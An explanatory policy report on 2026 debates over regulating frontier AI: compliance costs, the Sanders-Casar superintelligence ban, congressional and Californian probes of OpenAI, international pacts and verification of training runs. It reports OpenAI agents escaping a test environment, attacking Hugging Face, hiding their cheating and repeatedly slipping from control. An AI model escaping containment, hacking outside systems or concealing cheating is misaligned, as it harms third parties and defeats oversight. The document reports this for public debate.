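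A fixed cost is one that stays the same however much a company sells. Suppose that a law requires every AI developer to pay for outside tests, risk reports and lawyers, at a total of $5 million a year. Here is what happens to two imaginary developers that both keep 15% of their revenue as profit:

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $20 million |
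| Profit before the law | $3 billion | $3 million |
| Cost of complying | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.025% | 25% |
| Profit after the law | $2.995 billion | a loss of $2 million |

The law barely affects the large developer, but the small one has to raise its prices steeply, find new investors or close. If ten such small developers close and all their customers move to the large one, it gains $200 million in revenue. At the same 15% margin, that is $30 million in profit, six times what the law costs it. A company can therefore gain more from a rule than it spends to comply. Sacks and Andreessen have this mechanism in mind, and it would work just as well if the tests were useless.

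Costs can also rise with the number of models. Sacks argues that such rules suit a lab that sells a single model family, but do not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses build for their own use. If each model needed a $1 million audit, a lab with three models would pay $3 million, while a firm that had adapted 40 models for different clients would pay $40 million. But Amodei's audits are for frontier models, so this objection holds only if a badly drafted law treats an adapted model as a new one.

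Legislators can meet this objection by exempting small developers, and they already do. California's SB 53 applies only to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a training run. It reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The small developer in the table would spend nothing on those heavier duties, and a company just above the revenue threshold would spend about 1% of its revenue to cover the same $5 million in costs.

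In October, Sacks said that some ideas in a draft bill, which he described as written by Anthropic, "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected that the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

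Sacks has a point about the bill's computing threshold. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run at the threshold costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup could afford. A run of 10²⁷ operations would cost about $1.4 billion. Chips also get cheaper, so a fixed threshold catches smaller companies over time. Congress could raise the threshold every year to keep pace with the most advanced models, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing. A model that falls below the threshold in 2029 could be as good at hacking as the one that alarmed Amodei in 2026. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. An exemption generous enough to satisfy Sacks might leave some dangerous models outside the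 law.

Even so, this disagreement is about where to put a threshold, which is a much narrower dispute than the term "regulatory capture" suggests. The worry about capture also has the widest appeal of any part of the sceptics' case. The journalist Timothy Noah, for example, wants AI regulated and thinks Trump is a fool to say otherwise, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI (*There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, 2026).

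Sacks also has an interest. He co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in startups, the companies he says the rules would hurt. Amodei runs a leading lab, which such rules might protect. Each man's proposal would probably help the kind of company he has money in, so their motives give little reason to believe one over the other, and the dispute has to be judged by the numbers.

### "Slow yourselves down"

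The last argument is that no new law is needed because companies already have enough reason to be careful. Sacks made this argument most fully in September. He said that if Anthropic and OpenAI are leading AI development, the easiest way to prevent superintelligence is for them to "agree not to build it". According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he would not in exchange suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or let an approval process replace product liability, the rule that a company pays for the harm its defective products cause.

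Huang said in September that he wanted no new AI laws, according to Stan's *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, who drafted the voluntary accord that the labs signed that month, said that "every lab has the responsibility and incentive" to move at a pace that lets it train its models safely. Johnson asked the companies to "self-regulate", but said he would call the House back for a vote "if we had the solution". Trump told the UN that his Department of Justice would watch AI closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

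Liability has advantages over a licence. A lab knows more about its own models than any official, and if it must pay for the damage it causes, it has a reason to use that knowledge. It doesn't have to wait for permission, and legislators don't have to guess which dangers will matter. Sacks's worry about approval is also sensible, because a company might use a government certificate as a defence in court. Amodei's November plan deals with this by keeping companies liable even when they have followed every rule.

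But liability works best for harms that a company can afford to compensate. If a lab worth $200 billion causes $4 trillion of harm, it can pay at most a twentieth of the damages before going bankrupt, so even a perfectly selfish and well-informed lab would take too little care. In an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Liability can also be combined with other rules. Constantin points out that from 9 December 2026 the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person must prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the company was careless. The EU's AI Act separately imposes safety duties on the developers of the most capable models.

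"Slow yourselves down" doesn't solve the problem Amodei's argument starts from, which is that one company's restraint doesn't bind its rivals. He wrote in November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Sacks's suggestion of an agreement is better than asking one lab to stop alone, but it is hard to reconcile with his remark about cartels. Antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a pact between Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back better models could look a lot like such an agreement. Their lawyers would probably want some assurance from the government first. The pact would also leave out Google, Meta, Musk's company and every lab in China.

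Zuckerberg's claim about incentives is partly right, since a lab that released a disastrous model would lose its customers, but a lab that finishes second may lose them too. His own chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, seems less confident. Wang recently wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity staying in control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Meta would also lose from a collective slowdown because it is still trying to catch up with the leading labs. Huang's interest is more direct, because Nvidia sells the chips and labs that train fewer or smaller models need fewer of them.

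### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

Trump used the same UN speech to announce a new name for the technology. On 29 September he signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but does not change statutes or existing rules, contracts and grants. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the only consultation the order cites is a poll on Trump's social network. About 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over the only other option, "superior intelligence".

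Backers of renaming AI "super intelligence" hope the change will improve people's opinion of the technology. Trump argued that "artificial" makes it sound fake. The official explanation is that the new term better captures the "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of systems that do more than imitate human thought. Politico's reporters, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described a more immediate purpose, to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development". Stan reports that Huang has led the push within the industry. When he said "AI" during a White House panel, he corrected himself and promised, "I am going to get good at this".

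The new name also blurs a distinction that matters to those who want to restrict AI. Researchers and labs generally use "superintelligence" for the far more capable AI that Sanders wants to ban and that Altman and Brockman want to limit. The order gives the term the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. If the new usage caught on, a proposal to "ban superintelligence" would sound like a proposal to ban most modern software. There is no evidence that Trump or Huang intended this, and the order gives the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a better definition for Congress.

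The new term has had mixed success so far. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", but Giella found both terms on the websites of the State Department and the Department of Energy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said Congress would use the new term only for models that come close to deserving it.

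The name is also awkward for people who think the danger is exaggerated, because it draws attention to the power that worries others. Trump came close to admitting this on 4 December, when he said the technology "might be too super" at times and "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

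## Officials who want AI companies bound by law or stopped

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, agrees with Dario Amodei that the leading labs could cause a catastrophe, but he doesn't want those labs to keep building. He told reporters in September 2026 that if the labs' leaders admit they are losing control, "it is irresponsible in my view to allow them to ...". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also quotes Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, as saying that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk is "not how this works in any other industry".

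Sanders and Casar point to the companies' own promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay releases if its models outpaced its safeguards, and in 2025 OpenAI and Meta said that they would halt development in similar circumstances. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. This is a little unfair, since each promise is conditional and the companies could reply that the condition hasn't been met yet. But the companies decide for themselves whether it has been met, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a promise has been kept, which is a better reason for a law than any particular breach.

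### A permanent ban with prison terms

On 23 September Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently forbid anyone in the United States to build or deploy superintelligence. It would also immediately stop work on "advanced AI", meaning any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public.

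People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Casar noted that 20 years is also the penalty for building a nuclear weapon without authorisation, according to Common Dreams. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forcing a company to dissolve and cancelling its charter.

If superintelligence would be worth trillions of dollars to whoever built it first, a company might treat a fine of a few billion as a cost of doing business. The reason for harsher penalties such as prison is that executives can't pass them on to shareholders.

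The length of the pause is harder to defend, because it depends on how fast a government can build a department. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies. An AI department would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies it regulates, which pay far more. Even after a long pause, the department might be weak, because a president who disliked the law could appoint officials who approved everything.

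The bill faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). It has some support inside the industry, though. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

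British lawmakers have sought a similar ban on national security grounds. One supporter, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, said that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Sanders talks more about democracy and about a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs" deciding everyone's future. The British argument might appeal to conservatives who have no quarrel with rich companies, although some American conservatives are already interested. The former White House adviser Steve Bannon attended the same AI conference as Sanders in September.

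### Investigations and federal reviews

Other members of Congress want to know more about the companies before deciding what to forbid. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Sam Altman in September about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Hawley asked 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, and called it reckless that OpenAI continued testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

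Hawley also accused OpenAI of leaving important details out of its own report and giving the outside investigators too little information. He wanted internal messages and the reasoning behind executives' decisions. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, quotes his broadest question, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" Hawley said he would look into "the existential risk of new AI products" as well as the attack. Because he is a Republican, his inquiry makes it harder to dismiss this fear as a progressive cause, but it doesn't commit him to a view of how large the risk is.

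Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wrote to Altman asking him to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to judge the safety of OpenAI's models. The main weakness of such a letter is that the company can decline the request. OpenAI answered both senators with a statement that it had investigated the attack thoroughly, published a detailed report and was strengthening its security. As quoted in WGAU's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), the statement doesn't address Van Hollen's request for access.

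Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, would deal with this by setting up a bipartisan Senate select committee with the power to issue subpoenas, Basu reported. A chamber sets up a select committee to handle a particular subject. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico also called for one, arguing that Congress needs a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). By late November, Senate Democrats were debating how to put guardrails in place quickly in the next Congress (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

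A committee could help because AI touches defence, commerce, the courts and banking, so a bill can stall in several places. The Phoenix Focal's *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Gallego also wants to outlaw AI that trains itself, check new models for safety, and seek an arms-control-style deal with China and Russia. He goes further on self-training than Amodei, who proposes only a waiting period. A narrower bill from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them.

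Gallego's ban would need careful drafting. If "trains itself" means that no human takes part, a company could comply by having one engineer click a button. If it means that AI contributes substantially, every leading lab would probably already be violating it.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has the subpoena power that Gallego wants for his committee. He announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). He sued on 16 November.

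Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* sets out the following case:

- OpenAI knew that its models were skilled at hacking and could behave destructively or deceptively, yet it deliberately left out or removed protections while training and testing them.
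- It told the public that it ran such tests under strict control. In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped the test environment.
- It has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- It answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

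No court has ruled on these allegations. Bonta relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. A public nuisance is conduct or a condition that harms or endangers a community, such as a factory polluting a town's water. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the risky ones, and pay civil penalties.

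Bonta rejects what he calls "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because people chose to test models they knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Sanders instead emphasises that nobody can control the technology. Bonta's argument is better suited to court, since a judge can order a company to build a stronger test environment but can't do much about a technology nobody can control. His argument requires OpenAI to have predicted only that the agents might do something harmful, not what they would do.

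He also cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which it has made for nearly a decade, as evidence that the company knew the danger. Prosecutors can use a chief executive's warnings of catastrophe in the same way, which gives companies a reason to say less.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out one company for a challenge that every major lab has identified. He said that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct its models' behaviour, by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office on standards for the whole industry. The point about fairness is reasonable, but it doesn't help the public much, because if every lab has the same problem, Bonta has more companies to worry about. The claim of transparency should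 be tested, because Bonta says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and a court can establish what it handed over.

At least eight states were already suing OpenAI, mostly over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users. Florida, for example, accuses the company of marketing the product to children while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). California's legal theory covers people who have never used ChatGPT, because an escaped agent could attack any computer connected to the internet.

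If Bonta wins, his case could restrain a lab without Congress having to define superintelligence. But a court order would bind only OpenAI, and it would come long after the conduct that prompted it. A judge would also have to decide how secure a test environment must be for models that keep getting better at escaping.

### Calls for an international framework

Neither a California court nor Congress has authority over a lab in Hangzhou. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He can convene governments but can't compel them to agree. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to do nearly all of the work.

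The pact on human control that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed in November is less detailed and perhaps has a better chance of being adopted. Governments could accept it without first agreeing on tests, thresholds or an inspectorate. But a country could also sign it and change nothing, since no government will admit that its companies have given up control. To bind anyone, the pact would need to list things that a lab may not do, such as running an AI system that it cannot shut down.

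The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security was launched on 9 November with the support of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, have signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

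The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. The United States and China are home to nearly all the leading labs, so the Call is a voluntary commitment by some of the leading companies and few of the governments that could enforce it. The American absence is unsurprising because President Donald Trump told the UN in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Google's absence is harder to explain, since Google DeepMind's Hassabis endorsed Burnham's pact three weeks later. That pact sounds more ambitious but so far requires less of a company in practice.

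Shared alerts might still be useful, even to people who disagree about extinction risk. If one lab's agents find a new way out of a test environment, an alert can let other labs close the same hole before their own models find it.

### How China's leaders describe the danger

In October 2023 China's foreign ministry set out a principle similar to Burnham's in the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which calls on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The *Initiative* also asks them to make AI more explainable and predictable, and proposes testing systems according to their level of risk. China signed the Bletchley Declaration the following month.

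President Xi Jinping used similar language in April 2025, at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body. According to the official Xinhua account, he said AI brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. He called for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. He also called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable".

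"Controllable" has more than one meaning in these texts. In the same session, Xi asked for AI hardware and software that is "independent and controllable", meaning that foreigners could not cut off the supply. A Western reader may think of an AI system escaping from its makers, while a Chinese official may also think of American export controls and control over what citizens read.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to generate content that incites people to subvert the state. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment, and their providers must register their algorithms with the authorities. These binding rules require more of chatbot providers than American federal law does. But the measures exempt AI that a company develops without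 offering it to the public in China. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so the measures would not have covered a Chinese company in OpenAI's position, although other laws forbid hacking.

Chinese officials have also written about extreme risks. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, includes the possibility that AI could copy itself, acquire outside resources and try to seize control from humans. Amodei has similar worries. But the committee is a technical body, and its framework is guidance with no legal penalties.

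Western and Chinese statements differ most in whom they blame. Sanders describes American companies as the danger and wants the state to restrain them. Xi presents Chinese companies as part of a national effort that the party already directs, so he has little reason to warn the public about them. The foreign ministry's initiative criticises countries, rather than companies, for using technological monopolies and exclusive blocs to hold others back. It also insists on respect for national sovereignty, which would make it hard to negotiate access for foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres.

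### Deciding which systems to forbid

American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for an ordinary person to follow, and superintelligence is difficult to define precisely enough to meet that standard.

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence in two ways. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale arguably meet that standard. According to Stan, the bill itself defines it as a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, which is stricter but leaves open which humans count. If a model beat the average adult on 80 of 100 tasks but the best specialist on only 30, it would be superintelligent when compared with the average adult but not with the specialist. Whether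 an engineer goes to prison could depend on which comparison is used.

The other test is whether a system could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This describes the danger much better, but nobody can run such a test. Officials would have to infer the answer from lesser abilities. The bill lists some of these as "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. Casar said that the bill would ban systems that display them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating in July, so a literal ban on the capacity to deceive might cover models that already exist. The sponsors may be happy with that, but it would be a much broader ban than the bill's title suggests.

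The computing threshold for the pause has the opposite problem. Anyone can check whether a training run used 10²⁵ operations, but that number is a poor measure of danger. Sacks's objection to the same threshold in another bill applies here, since the pause would stop many systems well behind the frontier. The threshold would also miss more systems over time. If the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, in a little over four years developers could build the equivalent of today's leading models, which use a hundred times the threshold, without crossing it.

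Licensing handles this better than prohibition because a regulator doesn't have to define superintelligence in advance. It can use a rough numerical threshold to decide which models to examine, then judge each one on its test results and refuse those that look dangerous. The bill's charter system would work roughly like this after the pause, and so would Amodei's audits. Licensing depends on regulators who understand the models and can resist the companies, which would be difficult for a new agency. But an agency can correct a bad judgement more easily than Congress can rewrite a criminal law.

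### Checking restraint abroad

Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Several executives have set a similar condition for their own support. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, concerns an earlier bill and cites Hassabis as saying that he would back a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused, which means he would need some confirmation that they had.

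Sanders favors an arms control approach to AI. He told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan "was smart enough to understand that he had to sit down with Gorbachev". In 1987 the two leaders signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. That is a respectable record for an agreement between enemies, but AI models would be harder to inspect than missiles because a thief or a spy can copy one onto a few hard drives.

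Training a model is easier to detect than storing one. Assume, as before, that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and that it draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. Here is what a 100-day training run would need:

| Size of training run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations (the bill's threshold) | about 2,900 | about 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ operations (today's leading models) | about 290,000 | about 400 megawatts |

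Satellites and purchase records would probably reveal a 400-megawatt site, which uses as much electricity as a fair-sized power station produces. But a 4-megawatt site looks like any other data centre. The United States could therefore hope to verify a Chinese promise not to train models larger than today's, but it would have great trouble verifying the limit that Sanders and Casar would impose at home.

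Even when a site is visible, observers can't tell what its chips are doing. A company can use the same building to train a forbidden model or to answer questions for millions of users, and it could split a large training run among several buildings. Inspectors would need some access to the chips or to records of the computing work, and both governments would suspect them of spying.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has asked for "an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards". Such an agreement would fall far short of a worldwide ban, but it would let both countries find out whether inspections work before either has to rely on them for its security.

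## Leaders who fear the companies' power and society's dependence on them

In January 2021 Facebook and Twitter suspended the accounts of Donald Trump, then US president, after his supporters stormed the Capitol. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, had often clashed with Trump, but her spokesman said she found the suspension problematic. She thought lawmakers, not the managers of social media companies, should set the limits of free speech.

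Merkel worried about who had the power to decide; no product had malfunctioned. Bernie Sanders's complaint about "Big Tech oligarchs" is also about the companies' power, but most leaders who share this worry want companies that are smaller or easier to replace, rather than a ban on a technology.

### From elections to the "tech-industrial complex"

The concern about elections began with the complaint that social media companies controlled too little, which is almost the opposite of fearing their power. Facebook estimated that posts from a Russian propaganda operation reached as many as 126 million Americans around the 2016 election. In 2018 it admitted that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, might have obtained data on up to 87 million users.

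It's much less clear that either episode changed many votes. Gregory Eady and colleagues reported in 2023 that 1% of the American Twitter users they studied accounted for 70% of exposure to the Russian accounts, and they found no measurable link between exposure and changes in voting. But they didn't study the effect of a company deliberately changing what all its users see, which many politicians fear more.

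American antitrust officials under both parties worried about the companies' economic power. Trump's first administration sued Google and Facebook in late 2020, and Joe Biden's administration continued both cases. In August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. A year later he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. Leaders who fear these companies, by contrast, expect AI to increase the companies' power.

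In his farewell address on 15 January 2025, Biden said that an oligarchy of extreme wealth and influence "literally threatens our entire democracy", and compared its members to the "robber barons" of the 19th century (Olorunnipa and Wootson, 2025). AP's *Biden warns of dangers of ‘oligarchy’ of ultra-rich, ‘tech-industrial complex’ running country* (2025) quotes him as "equally concerned about the potential rise of a tech-industrial complex". He adapted the phrase from President Dwight Eisenhower, who warned of a military-industrial complex in his own farewell address in 1961.

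Biden described this danger only as he was leaving office, after four years in which he could have acted on it. He also had a partisan reason to notice it, since Elon Musk had just spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans win. The day before the speech, Biden signed an order to lease federal land to companies for giant AI data centres. He may have sincerely feared the companies and still thought the country needed them.

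### How control turns into danger

The argument starts with companies' control of things that are hard to replace, such as computing power, data or satellite internet. A company can hurt a customer or a government by withdrawing one of these, which gives the company leverage even if it never makes a threat.

Companies sometimes use their leverage openly. In February 2021, while Australia's parliament was considering a law to make platforms pay news publishers, Facebook removed news from its Australian service. It also took down the pages of some health departments and emergency services, which it said was a mistake. Within a week the government agreed to amend the bill and Facebook agreed to restore the news. In 2022 Ukraine asked Musk to extend his company's satellite internet to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He refused because he feared escalation, and he may have been right,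 but voters had not elected him to make that decision.

This leverage weakens oversight even without bribery. A ministry that keeps its email and records on a company's servers will probably hesitate to impose a penalty that might make the company leave. Regulators also need the company's engineers to explain its products, and may lose their own best staff to it.

When oversight is weak, a company can take larger risks before anyone stops it, and officials learn about its mistakes later. By then thousands of organisations may have built their work around the product, so withdrawing it would itself do serious harm. For example, a government can't safely close a cloud provider while its hospitals depend on it.

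AI could strengthen every part of this chain, in part by making strikes less of a threat. And if officials come to rely on a lab's models to understand those same models, they will have trouble supervising the lab at all.

The companies' leverage doesn't always prevent oversight. Australia still passed its law, in a changed form, and the European Union has fined Google billions of euros. Leverage usually seems to delay and soften the rules. That might be tolerable for news or search, but AI is now improving so fast that a delay of a year or two is a long time.

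### How one supplier's error spreads

If enough people depend on a company, it can also cause a disaster without wanting or using any leverage. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to Falcon, a program that detects attacks on Windows computers. One part of the program was written to read 21 pieces of data, but another part supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing item, it used memory it was not permitted to access. Because Falcon ran at the core of the operating system, this error crashed the whole computer. Many computers crashed again at every restart, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

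CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. According to Microsoft, it had by then reached 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows computers. But airlines, hospitals and banks owned many of the affected devices, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of America's 500 largest companies at $5.4 billion, about a twentieth of the $100 billion threshold for catastrophe in the MIT-led study. One faulty file caused these losses, without an attacker or advanced AI.

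The damage spread because otherwise unrelated organisations had installed the same software, Falcon. An airline's backup computer was vulnerable to the same failure if it also ran Falcon.

Companies have good reasons to choose the same supplier, even though this can make simultaneous outages more common. Suppose two banks use different small cloud providers, each of which fails independently on 1% of days. Both banks will be down on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Now suppose both move to the same large provider, which fails on only 0.1% of days. Each bank has a tenth as many outages as before, but every outage now hits both, so they are down together on one day in 1,000, ten times as often as before.

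Neither bank can see this in its own records, which have improved. Seeing it requires looking at the whole system, which in finance is the job of central banks, ministries and international watchdogs.

### What financial authorities have said

In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial authorities of the world's largest economies, examined how banks' growing use of AI might affect the financial system. Its report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, notes that some global technology companies now offer both AI models and the infrastructure that trains and runs them, which gives these companies "a high degree of control" over computing power, data storage and access to models. The FSB suggested that supervisors ask how critical an AI service is to a bank, how few companies supply it,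 and whether the bank could switch to another supplier.

At the time, financial institutions appeared to make little use of generative AI in critical functions, so the FSB was mostly describing a future danger. It might be hard to tell when that changes, because only a few of the 28 authorities that responded to the FSB's survey of its members said they asked firms how critical their AI applications were.

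In November 2025, the European Union's financial supervisors named 19 technology companies as critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The supervisors can now inspect these companies directly. Previously, they had to work mainly through the banks.

Concern rose sharply in April 2026, after Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview. According to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to the Treasury on 7 April to make sure they knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models. OODA Loop reported that the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended, but JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not. Most of these details come from anonymous sources, but White House economic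 adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

The subject that day was hacking. Anthropic had said that Mythos found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to City AM's *Andrew Bailey steers push for Anthropic to meet global watchdog over Mythos*. But hacking is closely related to the problem of relying on a single supplier. An attacker who exploits a flaw in software that every bank uses can hit all of them, much as CrowdStrike's error did by accident. To find such flaws first, banks may also need a model as capable as the attackers', and only a few labs can build one, so the banks' best defence could make them more dependent on those labs.

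Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the world's main watchdog for financial stability. In May he asked Anthropic to brief the board on what Mythos was finding, according to The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*. The board had to ask a private company for this information. In August Bailey wrote to the finance ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, that frontier AI might materially change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. He wanted authorities to support the safe release of models, and banks to make sure that their critical suppliers could withstand an attack (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

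Financial officials treat AI companies roughly as they treat a large clearing house, as a useful institution whose failure could bring down many others. They rarely talk about extinction or oligarchy. Their fear is less dramatic than Biden's, but they can do more about it because they already have powers over banks and, increasingly, over banks' suppliers.

### Europe's reliance on American companies

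European leaders also worry that a supplier whose systems work perfectly could still take orders from a foreign government. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of the European cloud market in 2025. That spring, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in The Hague, reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. The court nevertheless decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product.

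The same fear arose over AI in June 2026, when the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, reviving calls for "sovereign AI", according to Asianet Newsable. Such sovereignty can be partial. France has its own leading lab, Mistral, but Mistral depends on Nvidia's chips, so the US government could still put pressure on it.

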